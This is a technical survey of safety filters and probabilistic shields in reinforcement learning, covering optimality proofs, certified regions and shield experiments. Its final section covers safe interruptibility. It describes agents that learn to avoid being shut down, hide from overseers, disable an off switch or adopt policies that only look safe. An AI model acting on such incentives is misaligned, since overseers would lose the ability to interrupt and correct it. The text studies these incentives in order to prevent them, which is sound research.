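The safety requirement causes the loss of 1.39, which occurs with every method that keeps robots off the walkway, with or without a filter. Incomplete certification causes the loss of 2.03, which would disappear if engineers certified the side aisle. The remaining 1.05 is a learning loss, which shrinks as training continues. A filter can increase this loss if its overrides mislead the agent, or reduce it by preventing many useless crashes. Comparing only the robot in training with one that crosses the walkway would show a total loss of 4.47, less than half of which comes from incomplete certification.

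In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) looked for restrictions that don't lower the optimum. If a rule permanently forbids an action in some state, the agent may find only policies that are worse than the unconstrained best. But some rules concern sequences of actions. For example, a robot with a faulty motor drive might have to avoid two right turns in a row. A supervisor can then block a right turn on one visit to a state and allow it on another, so the agent can still try every action in every state and learn its true value. For known, deterministic environments, Chen derives a condition for checking in advance whether a given rule allows this. The approach doesn't work for a failure set, because a filter has to block a move into a collision however the agent reached that state.

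### What a perfect filter preserves

It would be natural to expect the overriding itself to cost something too, since the agent learns in a world where its choices don't always take effect. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect filter causes no such loss in the long run. They look for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to Pr[sₜ ∉ F for every t] = 1,

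where F is the failure set. Unlike a limit on the average cost, this allows no chance of failure at all. An action counts as safe if every state that could follow it, however improbable, is in the maximal safe set. A perfect filter φ is the least restrictive filter described earlier, which replaces only unsafe actions, and always with safe ones.

The agent trains in the filtered environment, which is the original environment with the filter built in. When the agent proposes a in state s, the machine executes φ(s, a), and the reward and the next state depend on that executed action. The agent needs no information about the filter. The theorem has three parts:

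- During training, the system never leaves the maximal safe set, whatever the agent proposes.
- A learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
- If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, then the same policy, running through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy in the original environment.

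The proof requires every training run to start in the maximal safe set. The dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time, the rewards must be bounded, and a perfect filter must exist. The sets and functions involved must also meet some technical conditions.

The first part follows from the usual step-by-step induction. The third compares two equations for the best achievable value. In the filtered environment, this value satisfies

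V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. It is never unsafe, and every safe action appears because the filter leaves it alone. The equation for the best safe policy takes the maximum over the safe actions directly, so the two equations are the same. Since γ is less than 1, they have only one bounded solution, and the best values are therefore equal.

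Suppose turning left is worth 3, turning right 5 and going straight 8, but going straight is unsafe. If the filter replaces "straight" with a left turn, proposing "straight" is worth only 3. The best proposal is then turning right, which is worth 5, as it would be for an agent that considered only the two turns. A poor replacement doesn't lower the best achievable performance, because an agent that has finished learning can propose the better safe action itself.

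The convergence result holds because the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process with bounded rewards, so existing proofs apply. Those proofs require certain conditions, such as trying every action often enough, and the agent has to meet them with the filter in place. The proofs are for simpler algorithms than most of those used with large neural networks.

Hsu and colleagues had already stated, for control systems in general, that one team can design the filter without knowing the task while another designs the task policy without considering safety. Oh and colleagues extended this separation to learning. In a related result, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that, for filters that pick the nearest safe action, the best achievable value is the same whether engineers treat the filter as part of the environment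 or build it into the policy. But their result takes the set of safe actions as given, and Oh and colleagues point out that without the maximal safe set it can't establish that the agent does as well as any safe policy could.

### When the certified region is too small

According to Hsu and colleagues, a perfect filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest, so real filters keep the robot inside a smaller certified region. The proof still holds for such a region if the filter blocks only the actions that could take the agent out of it. The agent then converges to the best return of any policy that stays inside the certified region, which may be far below the best return of any safe policy.

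Suppose an agent can collect one of two rewards, after which the run ends. One is worth 1 and lies two steps away in the certified region. The other is worth 10 and lies five steps away, along a path that is safe but not certified. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two are worth

1 × 0.9² = 0.81 and 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90

at the start. The confined agent learns to collect the nearer reward and loses 86 per cent of what it could safely have earned. Further training doesn't help, because the filter stops the agent before it ever sees the larger reward.

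The usual measurements would not reveal this loss. The agent's return rises and then levels off, as in any successful training run. Once trained, the agent always heads for the nearer reward and never triggers the filter. A low override rate is therefore no evidence that the filter only slightly reduces the achievable return.

The loss can also be out of proportion to the number of missing states. If engineers certify four of the five steps to the larger reward, the agent still earns 0.81. Oh and colleagues summarise their theorem as showing that a "sufficiently permissive" filter doesn't reduce final performance, but the proof covers only a perfect filter and doesn't bound the loss from a nearly perfect one. The example shows that no general bound based on the size of the region is possible, because one missing state can remove almost all of the achievable reward.

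However, a small region may not reduce achievable performance at all. If the distant reward were only 1.3, its value at the start would be 0.77, and a perfectly informed agent would ignore it. In general, confinement doesn't reduce achievable performance as long as the best safe policy would never leave the certified region and the filter allows all of that policy's actions. This is a much weaker requirement than a perfect filter. Engineers seldom know the best policy beforehand, but they may know roughly where it will go. For a delivery robot, certifying the aisles between the shelves and the loading dock probably helps more than certifying a much larger empty hall.

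In the braking example, the loss is gradual. A vehicle at distance d from the wall can safely travel at up to √(2bd), where b is its braking strength. At 10 m, the limit is 10 m/s if b is 5 m/s², but 8.9 m/s if the engineers assume 4 m/s². Underestimating braking strength by 20 per cent therefore lowers the speed limit by about 11 per cent.

The effect on the whole task depends on how much of it takes place near the boundary. A vehicle that enters a 100 m corridor at 10 m/s and stops at the far wall as quickly as it can takes 11 seconds with the correct region. With the cautious region it takes 11.25 seconds, only 2 per cent longer, because it starts braking a little earlier. But a robot that can see only 10 m ahead and must be able to stop within that distance has to keep to the lower speed all the way. Its journey takes about 12 per cent longer, ignoring the delay of the control cycle.

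Some of this loss may come from the safety requirement itself rather than from incomplete certification. If the brakes sometimes deliver only 4 m/s² and nobody can tell when, no policy that goes faster is safe, so any safe policy must give up that speed. If the brakes always deliver 5 m/s² but the engineers haven't confirmed it, a brake test would recover the lost speed. The maximal safe set in the theorem depends on the range of disturbances that engineers consider possible. When that range is too wide, a filter can be perfect by this definition and still limit the vehicle's speed unnecessarily.

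Some filters reduce performance even when their safe region is the largest possible. A barrier function, for instance, also changes safe actions. In the earlier example, it made the vehicle brake 12 m from the wall, although coasting was still safe. The agent can't follow a policy of driving at full speed and braking at the last moment, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

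Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard simulation benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. The agent controls a small car by applying torque to its left and right wheels. In the Goal task, it drives to a fixed target inside a square wall without touching the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it gets more reward the faster it drives around a circle and the closer it stays to the line, and it must not cross the surrounding wall. The car's sensors provide 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many for a grid computation.

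Oh and colleagues therefore trained a fallback policy and an approximate safety value by reinforcement learning in the simulator, and used them to build two filters. The value filter overrides the agent when the learned safety value is too low. The rollout filter uses model predictive shielding, simulating the fallback for up to 100 steps and treating a near standstill as the resting state. The fallback had learned to slow down near obstacles or turn on the spot until they were out of view, although nobody had trained it to stop the car.

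Oh and colleagues trained the agents with filters using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. For comparison, they trained SAC without a filter and ended each episode at the first violation, which indirectly discouraged violations. They also trained constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. They ran each method five times with different random seeds. The table compares the methods after 100,000 steps of the Goal task and 150,000 steps of the Circle task.

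| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | None | None | Similar to SAC | Highest |
| Value filter | Third most | Third most | Similar to SAC | Similar to SAC |
| SAC without a filter | Second most | Most | Similar to both filters | Similar to the value filter |
| CPO | Most | Second most | Much lower | Very low |

CPO needed much longer to converge. When Oh and colleagues trained it further, it caught up with the other methods on Goal. On Circle, it performed about as well as SAC and the value filter but worse than the rollout filter.

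The agent with the rollout filter earned a higher return on Circle because the filter reduced the learning loss. Confinement can't raise the best achievable return, since every policy available with the filter is also available without it, so the unfiltered agent must have settled on a worse policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near the circle often leads to the wall, and that the filter keeps the agent from wasting experience there. On Goal, where the direct path is often clear anyway, the filter made less difference to the speed of learning.

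These tasks are fairly favorable to filters. The circle lies entirely inside the wall, and from many starting positions the agent can reach the target without going near the pillars, so even a region much smaller than the maximal safe set could contain the best policy. Neither filter was perfect, and the good returns are better evidence for this weaker condition, that the region contains the best policy, than for the theorem. Matching SAC also doesn't show that a policy is optimal, because SAC itself was suboptimal on Circle.

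The comparison also leaves out the effort of making the filters. Training the fallback took two million steps, 20 times the budget for the Goal task and 13 times the budget for Circle. The violation counts cover only the later training of the task policy. This is reasonable if engineers build the filter in a simulator and reuse it for many tasks with the same machine and hazards, but it would be misleading for a machine that has no good simulator. The experiments were all in simulation, so they also didn't test how well the rollout filter works when its predictions differ from reality.

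### Studies that found a loss

In a July 2026 conference paper, Oh and colleagues present their theorem as a correction to the common view that filtering hurts performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), one of the papers they cite for that view, shows that filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one may not choose the best safe action.

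A robot with two driven wheels illustrates the problem. Suppose the long-run cost of driving the left wheel at speed l and the right wheel at speed r is

(l − 2)² + 10(r − l)².

The first term penalises a left wheel that turns too slowly, and the second penalises veering off course. The best command is 2 for both wheels. Suppose safety limits the left wheel to 1. The nearest safe command to the best one is then 1 for the left wheel and 2 for the right, which makes the robot veer and gives a total penalty of 11. Driving both wheels at 1 is also safe, and its total penalty is only 1.

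The agent makes this mistake if it has learned the costs without taking the filter into account. Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the lowest-cost safe action directly, instead of choosing freely and then correcting. Training in the filtered environment also solves the problem, because the agent learns that proposing 2 and 2 costs 11 while proposing 1 and 1 costs 1, so it makes the second proposal. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier paper, and the objection doesn't apply as long as the same filter is in place during and after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), on robots that compete against an opponent, follows the same rule and describes it as critical, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

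Gros and colleagues did not measure the size of the loss, which they note depends on the problem. They also found that algorithms that adjust the policy directly may follow biased updates unless they account for the correction. Such problems are part of the learning loss. The theorem guarantees that an optimal policy exists in the filtered environment, but not that a particular neural network will find it in a reasonable time.

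The second objection concerns the size of the region, and the evidence of a loss stands in this case. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) compared a fixed shield with one that changes during training, using "shield" to mean a verified fallback policy, which may act on continuous states. The paper's method, REVEL, starts with a simple hand-built controller and a region in which that controller is provably safe. The neural network may act as long as even the worst-case next state is in this region. After some training, REVEL builds a new simple controller that imitates the network as closely as it can while remaining provably safe, and computes a new region for it. This moves the certified region towards the behaviour the network has found useful.

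REVEL outperformed the fixed shield on four of ten control tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In a cruise-control task, the agent had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. The agent slowed down earliest with the fixed shield, while REVEL let it close the gap faster and brake later without crashing. Two learning methods without a shield, CPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), crashed into the car ahead.

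The agent could have earned more in the fixed-shield runs without becoming unsafe, so this loss comes from incomplete certification. The loss doesn't contradict the theorem, because a region built around one simple controller is far from perfect, but it shows the distinction matters in practice. The fixed shield performed better on the other tasks, which is consistent with the idea that a small region is harmless when the best policy stays inside it.

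Recovering the lost performance greatly lengthened training. Apart from two tasks with simple safety conditions, REVEL spent an average of 87 per cent of its training time computing new shields. On one of the road tasks, this took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. REVEL matched or outperformed DDPG on seven of the ten tasks and did only slightly worse on two others. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety condition during training on eight of the ten tasks, in some cases thousands of times per run.

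Anderson and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how far their method's average performance falls short of the best simple controller's. One term in the bound is proportional to the probability that the shield intervenes. They explain that when it does, the executed action doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. The bound is a worst case under their assumptions, such as a cost function with a single valley, so frequent interventions may do less harm than it allows.

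More recent evidence comes from robots that work from camera images. A world model is a neural network that compresses each image into a short code, called a latent, and predicts how the code will change. A filter that works from the latent can't distinguish two situations with the same code, so if one of them is dangerous, it has to block the action in both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) divides the recorded data into cells of similar codes and actions, and counts the safe transitions that share a cell with an unsafe one. If 300 of 1,000 safe transitions do, any filter that makes one decision per cell has to block at least 30 per cent of the safe transitions or let an unsafe one through.

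The same work tested filters on a planner that had to reach goals without touching obstacles. Without a filter, the planner reached most goals, but many runs ended with it touching an obstacle. Filters that used the planner's own latent, or one trained for both planning and safety, blocked so many safe actions that the planner failed to reach most goals. A filter with a separate latent trained for safety prevented most contacts and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. A reference filter that read the exact state from the simulator did equally well.

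This comparison isolates the effect of permissiveness, because the planner and the goals stayed the same. It supports both the theorem's conclusion that a good enough filter need not reduce performance and the objection that ordinary filters may reduce it a great deal. The restriction here comes from perception, so a faster computer wouldn't remove it. However, more runs ended with the robot touching a wall under the more permissive filter than under the other filters.

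### The freezing robot

A robot among pedestrians may stop and stay still because it can't find any movement that is safe no matter what the people around it do. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Hsu and colleagues say it was common in the early years of robot navigation around people. It can happen because the safe region is too small, for instance when the robot's fallback policy is poor, but it can also happen with a perfect filter.

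A robot that travels at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs half a second and 0.25 m to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 0.75 m in that time. If anyone might turn towards the robot at any moment, it may move at this speed only where nobody is within a metre of its path. At half the speed, about 0.44 m is enough. In a dense crowd the robot can only creep forward or stand still, even though most people would have stepped aside.

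This calculation counts a collision as a failure only if the robot is moving. If any contact counts, a robot that is slower than the people around it is never safe, because someone determined to touch it will eventually catch it. The maximal safe set is then empty, and the theorem doesn't cover this case because there is no safe state to start training from.

Under the more lenient definition, the theorem holds, but it guarantees only that the agent achieves the best return of any policy that is safe against every movement people might make. In a crowd, that return may be close to zero. The low return comes from the safety requirement as the engineers have written it, so neither a larger certified region nor more training will get the robot moving.

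Assuming that nobody near the robot approaches it faster than 0.5 m/s would reduce the clearance it needs at full speed from 1 m to 0.5 m, but the guarantee would no longer cover a child who runs up to it. Engineers could instead accept a small probability of collision, but then a filter could not simply let through every action that meets the limit.

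## Safety filters that tolerate a small probability of failure

A filter that allows no risk must block even an action that would lead to failure once in a million attempts. When outcomes depend heavily on chance, it can block nearly every action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested such a filter, called a shield, in a small simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, an agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 0.125, which would be acceptable to an operator who tolerated a probability of 0.2. The zero-risk shield prevented every fall but allowed only 2 per cent of the agent's choices.

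Designers often set a threshold, the highest acceptable probability of reaching the failure set during a run. A policy counts as safe if its failure probability is no higher than the threshold. Sometimes the threshold has to be above zero because every policy carries some risk.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

The common design is the δ-shield, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed. It uses the same risk(s, a) as the shields described earlier, which assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after action a. The shield allows the action if

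δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s.

Here δ is a ratio between 0 and 1 that limits an action's risk relative to the lowest available risk. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk. With δ = 1 it may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may take any action. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit because some states are dangerous whatever the agent does. If every action has a risk of at least 0.3, a fixed limit of 0.2 blocks every action, but the δ-shield still allows the safest one. Their shielded agents had fewer violations and performed better than agents without a shield in the arcade game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse.

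When at least one action has no risk, the ratio makes the shield block every action with any risk, because half of any positive number is still greater than zero. An additive version avoids this by allowing a fixed amount of risk above the minimum.

### Steps that pass separately and fail together

Heck and colleagues show the weakness of these checks with a three-step example. In each of the first two steps, the agent chooses between a careful action with no immediate risk and a shortcut that fails with probability 0.1. The third step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The threshold is 0.2.

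| Shortcuts taken | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| Two | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

The agent can therefore take one shortcut and stay within the threshold, but not two. At both steps, however, the δ-shield compares the same two risks, 0.19 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the careful action. With δ = 0.5 it allows both shortcuts, which together exceed the threshold. With any δ above about 0.53 it blocks both, even though taking one would stay within the threshold. A fixed limit of 0.2 on each action's risk also allows both, because the check at the second step does not count the risk the agent took at the first.

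The error grows with the length of the task. With twenty such choices instead of two, an agent that took every shortcut would fail with probability 0.89, and a δ-shield set to 0.5 would never intervene. A correct shield needs a memory of the agent's earlier choices, so that in the three-step example it allows the second shortcut only if the agent was careful at the first step.

### Why no shield can do both

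Ideally, a shield would keep every agent within the threshold and leave every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield, even one with memory, can do both.

Suppose the agent enters room A or room B with equal probability. In either room it can take a careful action, which never fails, or a reckless one, which always does. The threshold is 0.5.

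| Action in room A | Action in room B | Probability of failure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | Careful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Careful | Reckless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless | Reckless | 1 | No |

Suppose the agent is in room A and proposes the reckless action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the safe policy that is reckless only in A. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the reckless action in B, because otherwise an agent that is reckless in both rooms would always fail. But then the shield interferes with the safe policy that is reckless only in B. A complete record of the run doesn't help, because it doesn't show what the agent would have done in the room it never entered.

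The conflict disappears when the threshold is zero. No safe policy then uses a reckless action, so the shield can block every reckless action without affecting any safe policy. Oh and colleagues proved for this zero-failure case that a perfect filter doesn't lower the best safe return.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield can't observe what the agent would have done elsewhere, it has to make an assumption. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible. It keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added:

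added risk = Σ (probability of reaching the step) × (risk of the chosen action − lowest risk available).

The shield allows an action if this total stays within the difference between the threshold and the lowest failure probability achievable from the start. In the three-step example, that difference is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield correctly blocks it. In the two-room example, the difference is 0.5, and a reckless action in either room uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The shield therefore allows both actions, and an agent that is reckless in both rooms always fails. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the actions in any single run are consistent with some safe policy.

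The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the most dangerous actions everywhere else. In the three-step example, the worst policy fails with probability 0.271, so the agent must first reduce this worst case by 0.071 to meet the threshold. The shield therefore blocks the shortcut at the first step. Being careful there lowers the worst case by 0.081, to 0.19, and the agent may then take the second shortcut. In the two-room example, the shield blocks the reckless action in both rooms. It always enforces the threshold, but it also blocks many safe policies.

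A saturated shield also enforces the threshold, but it allows so much that adding any other policy would break the guarantee. In the two-room example, it might allow the reckless action only in A, only in B, or with probability up to 0.3 in A and up to 0.7 in B. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and some are more useful than others. If the only large reward requires the reckless action in B, a shield that allows it only in A is no better for the agent than one that allows no risk.

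Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield, so they work towards one step by step. Their offline method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's choices. It adds each choice to the shield if even the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow stays within the threshold. The order of the log matters, because adding a risky but useless choice early can leave too little room under the threshold for a valuable one later.

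The online method doesn't need a log. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, checks it after the episode, and may allow it from the next episode onwards. It can't safely make this change during an episode. In the two-room example, a shield that did so would allow the reckless action in whichever room the agent had entered, so a reckless agent would always fail. Updating between episodes keeps the probability of failure in each episode within the threshold, although failures still add up over a long training run.

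### Permissiveness and computing time

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks, with three agents and three thresholds for each. The table shows the results for the agents trained only for reward, with a threshold of 0.2. The percentages are the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed, with the probability of failure in brackets.

| Task | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
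|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | (0.125) | 2% (0) | 74% (0.125) | 94% (0.125) | 97% (0.125) |
| Power management | (0.479) | 77% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 87% (0.062) | 91% (0.097) |
| Drone, small map | (0.240) | 21% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 54% (0.160) | 66% (0.200) |
| Drone, large map | (0.912) | 16% (0) | 92% (0.139) | 73% (0.197) | 74% (0.200) |

The additive δ-shield had no effect in the power management task or on the small drone map, where the agents exceeded the threshold. On the large map, the agent stayed within the threshold, and the shield allowed more choices than either new shield. A δ-shield can therefore work very well for a particular agent, but engineers have to test it with that agent first. The original δ-shield behaved exactly like the zero-risk shield because a zero-risk policy existed in every task. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the zero-risk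 shield. The optimistic shield allowed 97 per cent of the choices on the large drone map, and the agent failed with probability 0.586.

The new shields did not always help. In the corridor with a threshold of 0.05, even the offline shield allowed no more choices than the zero-risk one. The same was true for an agent that moved at random on the small drone map, probably because such an agent seldom repeats a sequence of moves exactly. A version that considers only the current state allowed 81 per cent of that agent's choices at the 0.2 threshold, compared with 72 per cent for the offline shield, and still met the threshold. It allowed only 24 per cent of the reward-seeking agent's choices on the same map.

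These percentages measure permissiveness, not reward. The agent can lose most of its return because of one blocked step, as it can when a certified region is slightly too small.

Speed was not a serious obstacle. On a single processor core, the zero-risk shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 decisions a second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300, and the online shield 700 to 1,800, including simulation time. The new shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, compared with at most about 10 for the zero-risk shield. Long episodes are more of a problem for the online shield, which slowed on the small drone map from 2,200 decisions a second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. The largest model had 87,000 states, and the shields were given the exact value of every probability in it.

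### Letting the agent divide up its risk

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that receive only the agent's choice of action. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also require the agent to state how much risk it wants to keep for each possible next state. The agent starts with a budget equal to the threshold. An action passes if

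Σ P(s′ | s, a) · budget(s′) ≤ current budget,

where each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable there, and a failure state always costs 1.

In the two-room example, the agent can give room A a budget of 1 and room B a budget of 0, or the reverse. Either policy that is reckless in only one room can therefore run unchanged, provided the agent commits to it before knowing which room it will be randomly sent to. In the three-step example, the first shortcut has a risk of 0.1, so the next budget b must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9b ≤ 0.2. That limits b to at most 0.11, which is too little for a second shortcut with a risk of 0.19.

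Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield enforces the threshold and, under some technical conditions, still lets the agent come close to the return of any safe policy. This largely restores the result for zero-failure filters, but the agent's learning problem is harder because the remaining budget becomes part of the state and dividing it becomes part of every action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier method for known probabilities, says that enlarging the problem this way may slow learning. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a rule of thumb to divide the budget.

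### When the probabilities are unknown

A shield with a risk threshold depends on exact probabilities, which engineers rarely know. They need to know how often a gust will push a drone into a wall, whereas a zero-risk shield requires knowing only whether a gust can do so. A robust probabilistic shield estimates an interval for each probability from data and assumes the worst values within those intervals.

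Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take an interval that extends on either side of the estimate by

√(ln(2/δ_T) / 2N),

where N is the number of times the data contain the action in that state and δ_T is the accepted chance that this one interval is wrong. Suppose a model has 100 possible transitions and engineers want a 90 per cent chance that every interval is correct, which makes δ_T 0.001. If an action failed in 10 of 100 trials, its true failure probability could be as high as 0.295, and a shield with a limit of 0.2 would block it. With the same failure rate, the shield would need about 380 trials before it could allow the action.

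Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact, in a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. The robust shields met the required level of safety, and as the data increased, their agents' rewards approached those achieved when the probabilities were fully known. With limited data, the other shields often allowed too many failures, though their agents earned good rewards. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, however, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust shield could meet the safety threshold. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than these results.

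The experiments relied on a simulator in which every action could be tried in every state. On a real machine, the shield has to protect the agent while it collects the data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute the shield as the agent learns. They assume that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If an action's risk lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the limit is 0.2, the robust shield, which uses the upper end of the interval, blocks the action. The agent then collects no more data about it, so the interval may never narrow. Using the lower end instead lets the agent try the action, but the real risk may be as high as 0.3.

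Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues both knowingly ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable, so their shields can allow both shortcuts in the three-step example. Such shields can still be useful in practice. Galesloot and colleagues trained agents from recorded data alone, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In a Pac-Man maze, the average return of the worst 1 per cent of runs with a shield was higher than the average of all runs without one, whatever the amount of data.

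### Judging whole manoeuvres

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) use no model of the environment. Their agent chooses among options, which are behaviours lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction. A neural network learns from experience to estimate the probability that a whole option will finish safely. It builds this estimate from the safety scores that hand-written rules give each step.

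The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the agent would otherwise be equally likely to choose two options with safety estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, it will choose them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, so the shield makes the dangerous option less likely but doesn't forbid it.

Ascari and colleagues tested option shielding in a simulated city. At each step, the car had a 0.3 probability of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it had chosen, so braking just before reaching a pedestrian could fail. Compared with a shield that judged single steps, option shielding reduced violations by 75 per cent when the network learned during training, and by 98 per cent when it had learned beforehand. Collecting the data for that earlier learning may itself cause violations. The experiments also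 assumed correct rules, perfect sensors and a ready-made set of options.

The estimate covers only the current option, so risk can still build up from one option to the next.

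## How learning algorithms respond to being overridden

When a shield or other safety filter replaces a proposed action, the learning algorithm has to learn from an outcome that the agent's choice didn't produce. Some algorithms behave as if overrides didn't exist. Others learn to avoid overrides, either by acting more safely or by getting to where the overseer can't intervene.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside, because fetching matters more to its owners. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back in. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so fetching yields only 0.5 on average, ignoring discounting and the time spent going out. A robot that maximises its reward will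 therefore stay indoors and sort, although its owners meant the shutdowns only to keep it dry.

### A decision process in which actions can change

An ordinary Markov decision process can't represent the override separately, because it assumes that the machine executes whatever the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add a function

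P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. If P_A(a | π, s) is simply π(a | s), nothing interferes with the agent and the ordinary model applies.

Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator and stops the real machine if the test goes badly, as well as a safety filter that checks only the current proposed action. It also covers unintended changes to actions, such as those caused by damaged actuators.

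An agent that loses reward to overrides may learn to steer towards states where overrides are weaker, for example by hiding from an overseer or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. The agent may also learn a policy that doesn't trigger the override, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. This can be harmless, as when the agent proposes an action that the filter permits, but it is dangerous if the policy only looks safe to the overseer.

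### Why algorithms respond differently

Orseau and Armstrong first made the interruption act on the robot's behaviour, so that it looks as if the robot itself decided to go back inside. Once outside, the robot can then either fetch a box for a reward of 1 or go back for a reward of 0. When it rains, the operator forces it to go back.

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate for the executed action towards

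r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The maximum assumes that the agent will be free to take its best action next. Going outside is therefore worth 1, however often the operator forces the robot back in, and the robot keeps going out.

Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the robot executes next. Half the time, that action is going back inside, so going outside has a value of 0.5 and the robot learns to stay in. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, even if the operator then overrides it, so going outside has a value of 1 again. Orseau and Armstrong had proposed essentially this change under the name Safe Sarsa.

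Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms maximise reward directly by testing whole policies and keeping those that receive more reward, without estimating the value of individual actions. Overrides affect a policy's total reward like anything else in the environment, so these algorithms adapt to them fully.

| Algorithm | Value of going outside | The robot learns to | Adversarial incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
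| Q-learning | 1 | Fetch | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1 | Fetch | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.5 | Sort | State only |
| Direct reward maximisation | 0.5 | Sort | State and policy |

Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive because it accounts for future overrides but assumes that its current action will be executed. It may also fail to settle on any policy. Langlois and Everitt construct an environment in which the agent has a reason to change whatever policy it adopts.

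Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without overrides, provided that the machine executes every action in every state infinitely often. A strict safety filter violates this condition because it blocks every unsafe action. The agent then never updates its estimate for a blocked action, and may keep proposing that action forever if the estimate started too high.

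Orseau and Armstrong meet the condition by letting some interruptions fail, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. They prove that a failure probability of c/log t after t steps is sufficient, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7 per cent of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. That may be acceptable when an interruption keeps a robot out of the rain, but not when it keeps one from falling off a cliff. The result that Q-learning ignores overrides therefore applies more directly to occasional human interruptions than to a filter that must work every time.

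### Interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to provoke them. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet this definition under the usual convergence conditions, while ordinary Sarsa doesn't in general.

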